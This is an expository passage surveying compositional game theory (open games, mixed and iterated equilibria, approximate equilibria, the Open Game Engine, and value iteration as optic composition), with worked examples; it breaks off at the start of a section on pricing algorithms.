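*Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2020) keeps ordinary lenses, so the play and coplay functions remain deterministic, and puts randomness only in the equilibria. Each game specifies which mixed strategies, or probability distributions over ordinary strategies, are in equilibrium in each context. Utilities must be values that one can average.

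This is enough to solve matching pennies, which has no equilibrium without randomness. Let player 1 show heads with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*, and let player 1 win a penny if the coins match and lose one otherwise. Player 1's expected payoff is

(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1),

and player 2's is the negative of this. If *q* is above one half, player 1 always shows heads, and player 2 then prefers tails. If *q* is below one half, player 1 always shows tails, and player 2 then prefers heads. The only equilibrium is therefore *p* = *q* = 1/2.

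Sequential games are harder because, if the players in the first game randomise, the second game starts from a distribution over states, and each state has its own set of acceptable mixed strategies. Ghani and colleagues pick an acceptable strategy for each state and average these strategies, weighting each by the probability of its state. This uses a distributive law, an operation that turns a distribution over sets into a set of distributions.

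They test the rule on a game in which one company decides whether to enter a market and a second company sees the decision and responds. They require the second company's plan to be optimal after either decision, and get the expected answer, which is that the first company enters and the second stays out. They say they don't know what the rule does in general without this requirement.

The averaging rule can fail even in a small game. Player 1 chooses A or B, player 2 sees the choice and also chooses A or B, and both get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Suppose player 1 chooses A or B with equal probability. "Always A" is acceptable for player 2 after A, and "always B" is acceptable after B. Averaging them gives a mixed strategy in which player 2 tosses a coin to decide which to follow, and so matches player 1 only half the time. Player 1 expects 1/2 from either move and has no reason to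 change. The rule therefore counts this as an equilibrium, although player 2 could match every time by copying player 1. With optics, player 2 has to choose optimally after each observation, so only copying is acceptable.

Another difference concerns shared signals. Bolt's thesis includes a game in which two people have agreed to meet at a restaurant but forgotten which of two they chose. They get 3 and 2 if both go to the first, 2 and 3 if both go to the second, and 0 each if they miss each other. In the equilibrium where they randomise independently, each goes to their own favourite with probability 3/5. They meet 48% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 1.2. If they both see the same coin toss and let it decide, they always meet, and each has an expected payoff of 2.5. Neither wants to ignore the coin if the other follows it.

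In a correlated equilibrium, players base their moves on a shared signal, such as a coin toss, and none of them gains by deviating. Bolt models the coin as a chance move with a wire to each player. Ghani and colleagues allow only equilibria in which the players of a joint game randomize independently, and leave open whether their framework can include correlated ones.

### Infinitely many rounds

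Joining games in sequence produces any finite number of rounds, but it isn't enough for the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2017) begins with an operation called conditioning. If Y is the set of possible results of a round, the conditioned game Y → H lets the players in H choose a separate strategy for each result. Every one of these strategies must be acceptable, even those for results that never occur.

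Now let G be one round of the game to be repeated. An operator turns any game H into

F(H) = (Y → H) ∘ G,

which means playing G once, observing the result, and then playing H. Infinite repetition should be a game that F leaves unchanged, because one round followed by infinitely many rounds is still infinitely many rounds.

Ghani and colleagues construct such a game and prove that it is a final coalgebra of F. A coalgebra of F is a game together with a way of unfolding it into one round of G followed by the same game again. The final coalgebra is the most general, because every other coalgebra maps into it in exactly one way that respects the unfolding. A strategy in the final game assigns a strategy for G to every finite list of past results, and a play is an infinite sequence of results.

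The definition of equilibrium is circular. A plan is in equilibrium if its first step is acceptable in G, given how play will continue, and the rest of the plan is in equilibrium after every possible first result. If we started with no plans and added those that qualify, we would never add any, because there is no last round to begin from. Ghani and colleagues take the largest set of plans that satisfies the definition. This amounts to starting with all plans and removing those that fail after some finite history.

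This construction needs a solution concept we can check one round at a time. A plan passes if, after every history, no player wants to change only their move in the current round. The plan to cooperate until someone defects passes this test when another round is likely enough, so the construction includes the cooperative equilibria of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Checking one round at a time can miss a player who would gain only by changing their choices in infinitely many rounds. Suppose a player chooses 0 or 1 in every round, and gets a total payoff of 1 for choosing 1 every time and 0 otherwise. The plan "always choose 0" passes this check, because changing the choice in any single round gains nothing. Discounting, which gives later rounds less and less weight, excludes such cases. Ghani and colleagues deliberately allow any utility function on infinite plays, and leave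 the precise connection with subgame perfect equilibrium for later work.

They also assume that the repeated game has no starting state and that its coplay function returns utility unchanged. In an infinite game, the equation relating the coutility of the whole game to that of one round can have more than one solution, so the rounds alone wouldn't determine the game's coutility.

### Backward induction without a last round

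The final coalgebra can be used to check whether a given plan is an equilibrium, but not to find one. In *Backward Induction for Repeated Games*, Hedges (2018) tries to compute equilibria of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with a Haskell program. The program finds the Nash equilibria within each round by checking every pair of moves, and connects the rounds with Escardó and Oliva's product for sequential moves.

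Each round's payoffs count for a quarter as much as those of the round before. Since the payoffs in a round are 0, 1, 2 or 3, a player's total is a number in base 4, with one digit for each round. A program might never finish comparing two infinite strings of digits, so this one uses only the first four and treats very small differences as ties. After about five minutes, it finds that both players defect in the first three rounds and may do anything afterwards. With three digits, they defect only in the first two rounds. The later moves are unrestricted because of rounding, and Hedges expects that as precision increases, only permanent defection would remain.

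With a discount factor of one quarter, this game has no cooperative equilibria, although Hedges states that it does and leaves it as an open problem why the program doesn't find them. Defecting always gives a player 1 more in the current round than cooperating, whatever the other player does. All later rounds together have a weight of 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. A player who cooperates now can get at most 3 in each later round, for a discounted total of 1, while a player who always defects gets at least 1 in each, for a total of at least 1/3. Cooperating can therefore gain at most 2/3 later, which is less than the 1 the player gives up now.

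So the program's answer is correct, but the experiment doesn't show whether the method can find cooperation where it exists. Testing that would require a discount factor of at least one half, for which the base-4 representation no longer works. There is reason to doubt that the method would succeed even then, because backward induction with limited precision treats the infinite game much like a long finite one, and in any finitely repeated version both players always defect. Hedges suggests that the equilibria backward induction can reach may be a separate class, smaller than the set of all subgame perfect equilibria.

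### Beliefs, time and changing states

Bayesian Nash equilibrium puts little restriction on how players would respond to observations that never occur. Suppose the employer can also refuse to hire, which costs the employer 1 whatever the applicant's talent. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university because the employer plans to reject graduates. No belief about graduates could justify that plan, since paying either wage would be better for the employer than refusing.

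The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson developed sequential equilibrium for such cases. It consists of strategies together with players' beliefs about where they might be in the game, as *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (2024) explains. The strategies must be optimal given the beliefs, even at points that play doesn't reach, and the beliefs must be consistent with the strategies. In 2023, Bolt and colleagues called it an open question whether compositional game theory can include this concept. Research on computing sequential equilibria still uses standard game trees, for example in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025). Recent categorical work has studied other concepts. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* deals with approximate equilibria, and *Category of strategic games and presheaf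 corresponding to solution concepts* (2026) deals with Nash equilibrium and Pareto efficiency, which means that nobody can gain without someone else losing.

Bayesian open games are also restricted to a common prior. The same distribution determines what happens and what the players believe beforehand, so a player can't mistake a fair coin for a biased one. Bolt lists false priors, players with different priors and unbounded hierarchies of belief among the cases the framework doesn't cover. In such a hierarchy, one player has beliefs about another's beliefs about the first player's beliefs, and so on. In 2019, Bolt knew of no attempt to add the type spaces that Harsanyi introduced for these hierarchies. However, Bolt and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule is part of their definition of a decision, not of the rules for joining games. A modeller could therefore replace it with another way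 of updating beliefs, just as one can replace argmax.

Bolt and colleagues also use only distributions with finitely many outcomes, though they say their general construction works for continuous ones too. The infinite game of Ghani and colleagues doesn't extend to continuous time in the same way, because it consists of one round followed by another, and players who can act at any instant have no next round. Their construction also leaves out chance and changing states. Modelling a repeated game whose state changes at random between rounds, as in much of reinforcement learning, would require combining infinite repetition with optics.

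## Where equilibria fail to compose

Open games compose because each one specifies how its players would respond in every context. Other facts about a game carry over from the parts to the whole less reliably. We may know the equilibria of every part and still not know those of the larger game, and the larger game may have no equilibrium even when every part has one. Some of these failures can be repaired, usually by recording more about each part or limiting how the parts fit together.

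### Same equilibria, different games

An optimal strategy for one game is not always part of an optimal strategy for a larger game that contains it. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games*, by Ghani and colleagues, gives the repeated prisoner's dilemma as an example.

No formula, however complicated, can compute the equilibria of the whole from the equilibria of the parts alone. We can show this by changing one payoff. Suppose a suspect who informs on a silent partner gets 10 instead of 3. Informing is still better whatever the partner does, so (D, D) is the only equilibrium in both versions. Now add a second stage that contains no players and pays 2 to each suspect who stayed silent. The table gives one suspect's total payoffs.

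| | Original game, C | Original game, D | Changed game, C | Changed game, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner plays C | 4 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Partner plays D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the original game, both suspects now cooperate. In the changed game, each wants to do the opposite of the other, so the equilibria are (C, D) and (D, C). The two versions had the same equilibria before we added the same bonus to both, so no formula based on those equilibria alone could produce both answers.

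The two versions are different open games from the start. The suspects' best responses are the same in both when nothing follows the game, but differ when a later stage pays 2 for silence.

### Two maximisers without an equilibrium

A player with finitely many moves can always maximise, because a finite list of numbers has a largest member. Yet two such players may have no pure equilibrium between them, as matching pennies shows. In the version that Hedges uses in *Morphisms of open games*, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, and player 1 wins if the coins match. With H for heads and T for tails, the best response relation is a circle:

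(H, H) → (H, T) → (T, T) → (T, H) → (H, H).

From (H, H), for example, player 1 keeps heads and player 2 switches to tails. Every profile has a best response, and the parallel rule always preserves this property, since each player can respond to whatever the other is doing. But an equilibrium must be a best response to itself, and no profile in the cycle is.

Bolt and colleagues cite the lack of equilibria in such games as a reason to let players randomise. Nash's theorem then guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game, but the guarantee applies to the whole game and doesn't follow from its parts. A single player who faces fixed payoffs never needs to randomise, because some definite move is always at least as good as any random mixture.

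Matching pennies also gains an equilibrium if player 2 sees player 1's coin first. Player 2 then always shows the other side, so player 1 gets 0 either way and has no reason to change. Only one wire is new, so whether an equilibrium exists depends on the wiring as well as on the players and payoffs.

### Empty threats

Equilibria can include empty threats such as "always A" because the sequential rule ignores replies to moves that player 1 doesn't make. Hedges's thesis used a stricter rule to obtain subgame perfect equilibria, but Hedges later called this a failed attempt because the stricter rule and the parallel rule don't form a symmetric monoidal category together.

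The problem appears in a game where two players choose L or R at the same time. Player 1 gets 1 for L and 0 for R. Player 2 gets 1 for matching player 1 and 0 otherwise. The only equilibrium is (L, L). In the string diagram, the players' boxes are side by side, and the laws of string diagrams let us slide player 2's box to the right, into a second stage. This doesn't change the game, because player 2 still can't see player 1's move. But the stricter rule now requires player 2's choice to be good after every possible output of the first stage. L is a bad reply to R, and R is a bad reply to L, so redrawing the diagram removes the game's only equilibrium.

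In their paper on iterated games, Ghani and colleagues state a sequential rule of this stricter kind and say that it gives a symmetric monoidal category. The sliding box example contradicts this. But their infinite games don't depend on the stricter rule, because the conditioning operator, which lets players choose a separate strategy for each observation, already serves the same purpose.

In the game with moves A and B, we can start with a player 2 who observes nothing and then condition on player 1's move. Player 2's replies to A and to B must then both be optimal, so only "copy" remains. In the game with L and R, player 2 observes nothing, so there is nothing to condition on, and (L, L) remains an equilibrium wherever we draw the box. The conditioning operator requires optimal replies only to what players can observe. Its drawback is that modellers have to insert it themselves, so the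 choice between Nash and subgame perfect equilibrium becomes part of the description of the game.

### States and the market entry game

Hedges's own repair changes only the analysis of the game, not its description. A state of an open game pairs a strategy profile with a continuation under which the profile is an equilibrium, whatever happened beforehand. For example, when a loaf costs 2.50, "always sell" gives a state but "sell if dry, feed if wet" doesn't, although the farmer accepts both strategies after a dry summer.

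We can join states in sequence by working backwards. Let H follow G, and let τ be a state of H under the continuation *k*. Fixing τ produces a continuation for G. If σ is a state of G under that continuation, then (σ, τ) is a state of the joint game under *k*. Hedges calls this backward induction. For sequential games in which players see all earlier moves, Hedges proves that the states of the whole game are its Nash equilibria. Hedges calls a state separable if it can be built from a state of each stage, and proves that the separable states are the subgame perfect equilibria.

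Hedges applies the method to the market entry game, the earlier example of external choice. If the newcomer enters, each company chooses whether to fight, for example by selling at a loss, or accommodate, for example by keeping prices high. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 0 and the established company gets 2. The table gives the payoffs after entry, with the newcomer's first.

| After entry | Established company fights | Established company accommodates |
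|---|---|---|
| Newcomer fights | −3, −1 | 1, −2 |
| Newcomer accommodates | −2, −1 | 3, 1 |

In one place Hedges prints −3 instead of −1 for the established company when both fight, but the equilibria are the same with either number. A strategy profile says whether the newcomer enters and what each company would do after entry, so there are eight. Three are Nash equilibria:

- The newcomer enters, and both companies accommodate.
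- The newcomer stays out and would accommodate after entry, while the established company would fight.
- The newcomer stays out, and both companies would fight after entry.

When the established company plans to fight, the newcomer can get at most −2 by entering, so it stays out and the established company never has to carry out its threat. But the newcomer would always accommodate after entry, since accommodating gives it a higher payoff than fighting, whatever the established company does. The established company would then get −1 from fighting and 1 from accommodating.

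We find the separable states by starting with what follows the entry decision. Hedges proves that a state of an external choice consists of a state for every branch. Staying out involves no further decisions, and after entry the only state is for both companies to accommodate, so the newcomer enters. The two equilibria with threats are states of the whole game, but they aren't separable, because the companies' plans after entry are not a state of the entry branch.

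Working backwards also shows that every finite game in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves has a pure equilibrium. Hedges proves that a player with finitely many moves has a state under every continuation. If two stages both have this property, so does the game that joins them in sequence. Matching pennies therefore has a pure equilibrium when player 2 sees the first coin.

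Simultaneous moves are harder. Joining separate states of the two companies covers only games in which neither company's payoff depends on the other's move, so, as Hedges points out, we have to use ordinary game theory to find that both companies accommodate after entry. Where we cut a game into stages also matters. If we cut the L/R game between its two players, the second stage has no state, because no single choice by player 2 matches both L and R. The equilibrium (L, L) is then not separable, even though it contains no threat. The theorem avoids this by requiring that players see all earlier moves. The sliding box that broke the stricter sequential rule is therefore still a problem, but it now affects only how we analyze a game, not the game itself.

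### Preferences that don't carry over

In Capucci and colleagues' framework, arenas can be joined in sequence or in parallel, offered as a choice, or reparametrised. Only sequential and parallel composition carry over directly to games whose players already have selection functions. For choice and reparametrisation, there is no canonical way to obtain the new selection function from the old ones.

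Suppose a player can choose which of two arenas to play. The first offers move *a*, worth 2, and move *b*, worth 1. The second offers *c*, worth 5, and *d*, worth 4. Applying argmax to each arena separately selects *a* in the first and *c* in the second. The player should choose *c* if both arenas pay in pounds, but *a* if the first pays in pounds and the second in pence. The two argmax functions are the same in both cases, because neither compares rewards from one arena with rewards from the other.

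When the environment chooses the arena, players prepare a strategy for each arena but receive a reward only from the one they play. That reward can't be used to judge their other strategies. The modeller must decide whether to accept any strategy for an unplayed arena, as in Nash equilibrium, or require a good one, as in subgame perfection.

Reparametrisation fails because it would have to move preferences in the wrong direction. The lens that a modeller places above an arena turns new strategies into old ones, so we can use it to translate the strategies that a selection function for the new strategies accepts. But a finished game has a selection function for the old strategies, and we would need to turn it into one for the new strategies.

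Cloning is a simple example. One decision gives a reward of 3 for A and 0 for B, and another gives 0 for A and 1 for B. Two separate maximisers choose A in the first and B in the second. If a clone lens forces both decisions to be the same, the pair (A, B) is unavailable, and only discarding it leaves no acceptable move. The right choice depends on how the agent combines its rewards, as in the prisoner's dilemma played by a single agent, and we can't work that out from the two argmax functions.

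As with regrouping players, the repair is to finish the arena before attaching any preferences. Capucci and colleagues are looking for a better solution. Since argmax has the same definition for every set of strategies, a modeller can attach it afresh after each change to the arena. They leave open what makes this uniform assignment possible mathematically. An answer might allow operations on arenas to extend to complete games whose players all follow the same rule. The modeller would still have to specify how an agent combines several rewards into one before applying argmax.

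### Approximate equilibria

Modellers rarely know payoffs exactly, so they may want to accept strategies that are nearly optimal. Ghani defines an operation T with a tolerance ε. For a selection function G and a valuation *k*,

*x* is in (T_ε G)(*k*) if *x* is in G(*k*′) for some *k*′ whose values all lie within ε of those of *k*.

A move is ε-optimal if it is exactly optimal for some valuation close to the real one. For a player who maximises over finitely many moves, T_ε accepts every move whose payoff is within 2ε of the best. The factor is 2 because we can raise a move's payoff by ε and lower all the others by ε. Ghani extends the definition to open games by allowing the same changes to the continuation.

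For simultaneous moves, approximation composes exactly:

T_ε(G ⊗ H) = T_ε G ⊗ T_ε H.

The right side lets us change each player's payoffs separately, while the left side requires one changed table that works for both. In the prisoner's dilemma with ε = 0.5, each suspect finds cooperation acceptable if the other cooperates. We raise player 1's payoff at (C, C) from 2 to 2.5 and lower it at (D, C) from 3 to 2.5, then make the same changes for player 2 at (C, C) and (C, D). The changes never conflict because each cell contains a separate number for each player, and (C, C) is an exact equilibrium of the new table. Ghani's proof of the full equation requires moves with decidable equality, which means we can always determine whether two moves are the same, as we can in any finite set. Ghani describes the result as unexpected.

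Ghani also uses T to measure the distance between two selection functions over the same moves and outcomes. The distance is the infimum of all ε for which T_ε of each function accepts everything the other accepts, under every valuation. For example, a maximiser and a player who accepts anything within 0.5 of the best are 0.25 apart. If we replace both players in a simultaneous game with players at most ε away, the new game is at most ε away from the old one, so the errors don't accumulate. But the distance measures changes in payoffs, and it can be small even when behaviour changes a lot. Two suspects who will each forgo up to 1 are only 0.5 away from maximisers, yet we saw that all four profiles of the prisoner's dilemma are then equilibria.

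Sequential games need a further condition. Ghani requires coplay not to increase the difference between two values that come back. A stage that converted pounds into pence would violate this, because it would turn an error of 0.01 into an error of 1. Under this condition, Ghani proves that every approximate equilibrium of the whole is an equilibrium of the approximated parts:

T_ε(H ∘ G) ⊆ T_ε H ∘ T_ε G.

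Ghani doubts that the reverse inclusion can be proved, but gives no counterexample. We calculated the following one ourselves. Suppose a farmer can take grain to market by road *y*₁ or road *y*₂. The market is a stage without players. It outputs "delivered" in both cases, and returns *r* for *y*₁ and *r* + 0.5 for *y*₂, where *r* is the price of the grain. Coplay only adds a fixed amount for each road, so it satisfies Ghani's condition.

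We first approximate the parts. The farmer's two payoffs are *r* and *r* + 0.5, and we may change each by up to ε. Once ε is at least 0.25, we can raise the first and lower the second so that both become *r* + 0.25, and the farmer accepts *y*₁. The market has no players and is always in equilibrium, so the approximated parts together also accept *y*₁.

When we approximate the whole, the continuation is a single number, *r*, because the only output is "delivered". We can change *r* to any *r*′ within ε of it, but the roads are then worth *r*′ and *r*′ + 0.5, so *y*₂ is still better by 0.5. The approximated whole therefore never accepts *y*₁, however large ε is, and the reverse inclusion is false.

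The two calculations disagree because uncertainty about the price of grain affects both roads equally. Approximating the farmer's decision on its own loses this connection. The right calculation depends on where the error comes from. If the farmer doesn't care about a loss of 0.5, the modeller can give the farmer a looser selection function and compose the games as usual, and *y*₁ is acceptable. If the farmer is a strict maximiser and only the market price is uncertain, the modeller should approximate the whole game.

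The inclusion that Ghani did prove is still useful because any profile ruled out for the approximated parts is also ruled out for the approximated whole, so we need to check only the profiles that remain. Ghani adds, without giving the proof, that replacing parts of a sequential game can increase the distance between the whole games, but only by a bounded amount. This would let a modeller set a limit on the total error.

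### The cost of finding equilibria

An open game has a best response relation for every context, but there are too many to write down. A player with 10 moves and 100 possible levels of utility has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible continuations, and a computer listing a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to list them all. If two such players move at the same time, a continuation assigns a pair of utilities to each of the 100 combinations of moves, so there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible continuations.

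Argmax makes the table unnecessary because it is a short rule that applies to any continuation. With 10 moves, this means finding the largest of 10 numbers. The composition rules then let us check a given profile with little computation. If 20 players choose simultaneously between two moves, we compare each player's current payoff with one alternative, which takes 20 comparisons. But the rules don't indicate which profiles to try, so we might have to check all 2²⁰, or more than a million, and with 10 moves per player there are 10²⁰.

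Allowing players to randomise doesn't remove the difficulty. Hedges notes that mixed equilibria are hard to compute even approximately, and takes this as a sign of "inescapable limits" on what compositional methods can achieve. This is an intuition, not a theorem, but it is reasonable because open games can represent any finite simultaneous game, so a fast general method for solving them would also solve the hard cases.

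Some sequential games are much easier to solve. Suppose a supply chain has 20 stages, each of which receives one of 10 products, turns it into one of 10 others, and passes a single price back. Starting from the last stage, we find the best choice for each product that could arrive and record its value for the stage before. This takes 10 × 10 calculations per stage, or 2,000 in all, although there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of choices. But if the last player could see all 19 earlier choices, their strategy would need a separate reply to each of 10¹⁹ histories. Splitting a game into parts therefore makes it easier to solve only when little information passes between the parts.

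### Is emergence the opposite of compositionality?

Hedges takes a general view of such failures in a blog post quoted in Squishy Computer's *Compositional components, emergent protocols*, claiming that the opposite of compositionality is emergent effects. If a system is more than the sum of its parts, we can't understand it from the parts alone, and the usual scientific method of dividing things into smaller components fails. Hedges also claims, in a passage of the post quoted in Lambda the Ultimate's *On compositionality* (2018), that compositionality is "extremely delicate" but worth great effort to achieve.

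The prisoner's dilemma with a bonus supports the first half of this view. Someone who knew only the equilibria of the two versions could not have predicted how the bonus would affect them. But although game theory is full of emergent effects, Ghani and colleagues found a compositional description of it by recording more about each part, a result they call somewhat surprising. If we know best responses in every context, we can predict the effect of the bonus. Whether an effect counts as emergent therefore depends on the description as well as on the system.

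Almost any system becomes compositional if we may record everything each part would do in any possible surroundings, so calling a system compositional risks claiming too little. The resulting description may be as useless as a table with 10²⁰ rows. Compositionality is useful when the descriptions of the parts stay short, as they do for a player who follows argmax. By that standard, open games work well for describing large games but much less well for solving them.

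Hedges's later work studies emergence directly. *Emergent effects and contextual behaviours in categorical systems theory* (Hedges, 2022) repeats a conclusion from two years earlier, that the promised benefits of applied category theory are still hard to realise. In 2023, Hedges and Capucci organised a workshop on non-compositionality in complex systems. *How naive dynamic programming can fail* (Bumpus, 2023), a post written after the workshop, proposes using cohomology to study what prevents algorithms from solving problems part by part. Cohomology is a branch of mathematics that can measure how local solutions fail to fit together into a global one.

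In a 2024 post for the CyberCat Institute, Hedges suggests that emergence could be useful. The example is a chain of components that predict observations from causes and infer causes from observations. If the predictions are fixed, we can train the inferences one component at a time, starting at the end of the chain, and they converge to the correct inferences for the whole chain. Hedges and Toby Smithe conjecture that this breaks down if the components learn to predict and infer at the same time. The system might then settle on false beliefs even in an environment that never changes. Hedges hopes that the same interactions between components might produce intelligence and creativity, but admits that nothing is yet known about how such a system would behave.

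## Software, learning algorithms and AI systems as players

The Open Game Engine is open source software that automates the tedious work of checking equilibria. Its developers belong to the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics, or CyberCat Institute. According to the institute's *Open Game Engine* page, the engine extends the programming language Haskell with a notation for describing games.

### What the engine checks

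A modeller describes a game in blocks of five entries each. All the entries except the operation correspond to the sets in the type of an open game. The table shows how they might fill in the entries for the farmer who can sell grain or feed it to the animals.

| Entry | Meaning | For the farmer |
|---|---|---|
| inputs | observations (X) | a dry or a wet summer |
| feedback | coutility (S) | nothing |
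| operation | what happens in the block | the farmer decides |
| outputs | moves (Y) | sell or feed |
| returns | utility (R) | the money from that move |

The operation can be a decision, a function or a whole game that the modeller has already written. Haskell checks that the types of connected blocks match before it runs the model.

According to the CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025), every game in the engine consists of two functions. One turns a strategy profile into a lens, or into an optic if the game involves chance. The other takes a strategy profile and a context, and evaluates each decision. For each one, the engine returns a record of the move and its payoff, the best available move and its payoff, and what the player could and couldn't see. In the mathematical theory, the evaluation would only be a yes or no. For the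 prisoner's dilemma at (C, C), each suspect's record would contain a payoff of 2 for C and a better payoff of 3 for D.

The engine therefore checks whether a strategy profile is an equilibrium, but the modeller has to supply the profile and, if the game has loose wires, the context. To search for an equilibrium, the modeller can check many profiles, or use the records to switch each player who has a better move to that move, all at once, and then check again. If repeating this leads to a profile where no player has a better move, that profile is an equilibrium, though perhaps not the only one. The search may also go on forever. In the game where two players want to choose the same letter, a search that starts at (A, B) moves to (B, A) and then back again.

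### Irrigation, networks and a blockchain

Frey and colleagues use open games to compare irrigation systems in Nepal, where farmers near the source can leave too little water for those further down. They describe one farmer's plot as a module that takes in a player, a water level and an optional penalty, and returns the remaining water level. They use this module in three versions of the system. The simplest is three plots in a row. In the second, an outside monitor earns a fixed wage for penalising farmers who take too much. In the third, the farmers take turns as monitor, and the monitor may use a fourth field that gets enough water only if everyone upstream has followed the rules.

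The same paper describes a four-stage market for carbon dioxide permits, in which companies receive permits, produce, trade permits and produce again. The production module appears twice, and the later trading stage affects what a permit is worth at the beginning. Frey and colleagues describe these games without solving them.

Di Lavore and colleagues give a more systematic method for network games, with rules that turn any network of players into an open game where each player's payoff depends only on that player and their neighbours. In one of their examples, players decide whether to invest in something that also benefits their neighbours. With a cost of 0.5 and a parameter of 0.1 for how satisfied players already are, an investor gets 0.5, while someone who doesn't invest gets 1 if a neighbour invests and 0.6 otherwise. Not investing gives a higher payoff in both cases, so nobody invests.

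The CyberCat Institute's *A Software Engine For Game Theoretic Modelling* (2022) uses the engine to look for attacks on a simplified version of Ethereum's protocol. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record made of blocks, and its participants must agree on the latest block. In each episode of the model, a proposer may add a block, and two validators vote for the block they consider the latest. The protocol pays them in the next episode if their choices lie on the chain with the most votes.

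The model contains only one episode, and its context is the existing chain and a continuation that calculates the next episode's payments. With the reward and the validators' fee both set to 2, the engine confirms that honest behaviour is an equilibrium. Suppose the previous proposer held back a block and released it late, so the validators see two candidates for the latest block, neither with any votes. Both validators voting for the honest block is an equilibrium, but so is both voting for the late one, so the payments don't stop validators from supporting the attacker.

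If the validators choose between the two blocks at random, the engine calculates that each could do better by changing their vote. The institute explains that random votes may conflict, in which case the validators get no reward. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a vote for either block matches the other validator's random vote half the time. Presumably some other detail of the model, such as how it handles ties, makes one block the better choice.

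The attack depends on when the proposer sends a block, but the engine does not represent time. The modeller has to add the late block by hand, which requires already knowing about the attack. The institute notes that choices about timing are also hard to model with game trees. The institute is also applying the engine to token auctions and other smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements on a blockchain, with a grant from the Ethereum Foundation.

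In its 2023 proposal on AI safety, the Institute for Categorical Cybernetics claims that its models are "2 orders of magnitude faster and cheaper to build". The proposal gives no measurements to support this figure, which comes from the engine's own developers. Hedges also co-founded 20squares, a startup that does economic modelling for blockchain projects, according to a Foresight Institute speaker profile. The irrigation example makes some saving plausible, since a change to the plot module carries over to all three versions, but it doesn't show how much time a modeller would save. The institute adds that its models are not inherently more accurate than others.

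### Payoffs and gradients

A neural network also consists of parts that pass information forward and values back. Suppose the first of two layers multiplies its input by *a* and the second multiplies the result by *b*. If the input is 2, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the first layer produces 6 and the second produces 30. To train the network to produce a larger number, we need the gradient, which measures how fast the output grows as each parameter increases. The second layer's input is 6, so the gradient for *b* is 6. The second layer sends back the value of *b*, which is 5, and the first layer multiplies it by its own input of 2 to get a gradient of 10 for *a*.

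This procedure is backpropagation. Each layer acts as a lens because its backward map needs both the original input and the value that comes back, just as the bakery needed to know how much flour it had received. In the framework of Capucci and colleagues, the network's parameters correspond to strategies and the gradients to rewards. A rule that adjusts the parameters replaces the selection function.

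A generative adversarial network already contains two opposing players. One network produces fake images and the other scores how fake they look. Both receive gradients of this score, but the first adjusts its parameters to lower it and the second to raise it. The scoring network also scores real images, so it appears twice in the string diagram. Capucci and colleagues copy its parameters to both boxes and add up the gradients that return, so that the two boxes count as one player.

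According to Capucci, games differ from ordinary networks in the step that divides feedback among the parts. In the network above, the gradient for both parameters together is the pair (10, 6), and giving 10 to one layer and 6 to the other loses no information. In a game, the Nashator divides the payoff function between competing players and discards the payoffs they could get only by changing their strategies together.

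Gradients can be split by parameter because they describe tiny changes, for which the effect of changing two parameters is the sum of the separate effects. Larger changes don't add up this way. Suppose *a* and *b* both start at 0, and the payoff is *a* × *b*. Changing only one of them to 1 leaves the payoff at 0, but changing both raises it to 1. Two separate players would stay at 0, while a coalition that compared all the options would switch both. But the gradient at this point is (0, 0), so a single learner that controls both parameters and follows the gradient would also stay at 0. Training a system as one unit therefore doesn't guarantee it will find every joint improvement.

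### From checking to learning

The CyberCat Institute turned the engine into a learning program by making each decision return its payoff instead of a record for checking equilibria. An optimiser outside the engine receives this payoff, then repeatedly adjusts the strategy to raise it and reruns the game.

The optimiser must also account for how a move affects later payoffs. For a single decision-maker who knows the rules, value iteration can calculate this. Suppose a farmer has a field that is either fertile or poor. Planting earns 10 if the field is fertile and 4 if it is poor, and either way the field is poor next year. Resting the field earns nothing but makes it fertile next year. Income next year counts for 0.8 times as much as income now. We start by valuing both kinds of field at 0, then repeatedly update each value to the highest possible sum of this year's income and 0.8 times the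 value of next year's field.

| Round | Value of a fertile field | Value of a poor field | Best use of a poor field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | plant |
| 2 | 13.2 | 8 | rest |
| 3 | 16.4 | 10.56 | rest |
| in the limit | 27.8 | 22.2 | rest |

A fertile field is always worth planting. For a poor field, planting looks better in the first round because the calculation does not yet include future payoffs. In the second round resting is better, since it is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and planting is worth 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2.

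Once we fix the farmer's strategy, one year is a lens. Its forward map turns this year's field into next year's field, and its backward map adds this year's income to 0.8 times the value that comes back. A list of values for the two kinds of field is a continuation. Each round of the calculation therefore places one more year in front of a continuation, just as we placed the mill in front of the bakery. Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto show in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition* that value iteration works this way in general. Their result explained why the engine could reproduce a model of an environmental dilemma in 2019, before any theory covered that use.

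In reinforcement learning, a learner that doesn't know the rules estimates these values by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, by Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto, extends the approach to this case. According to the institute, the extension was a small step in theory but required working out many practical details.

Value iteration for one farmer always converges, because each round reduces the remaining error by at least a fifth. With several learners this guarantee no longer holds, since each one's continuation depends on strategies that the others are still changing. Both situations arise in the institute's pilot project with a major airline, which models a ticket market where connecting flights link routes. The institute can fix one airline's pricing policy and learn the best response, with strong guarantees of convergence, or let both airlines learn at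 once, with few guarantees. It says joint learning usually works very well in practice, but gives no figures in its report on the project.

### Do pricing algorithms learn to collude?

Economists have studied joint learning in detail for pricing, because sellers whose algorithms learn to keep prices high could harm buyers without any agreement between the sellers. A standard model assumes that buyers choose between two sellers or buy nothing. If both products have a quality of 2 and cost 1 to make, seller 1's sales are

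q₁ = w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + 1), where w₁ = exp(4(2 − p₁)) and w₂ = exp(4(2 − p₂)).

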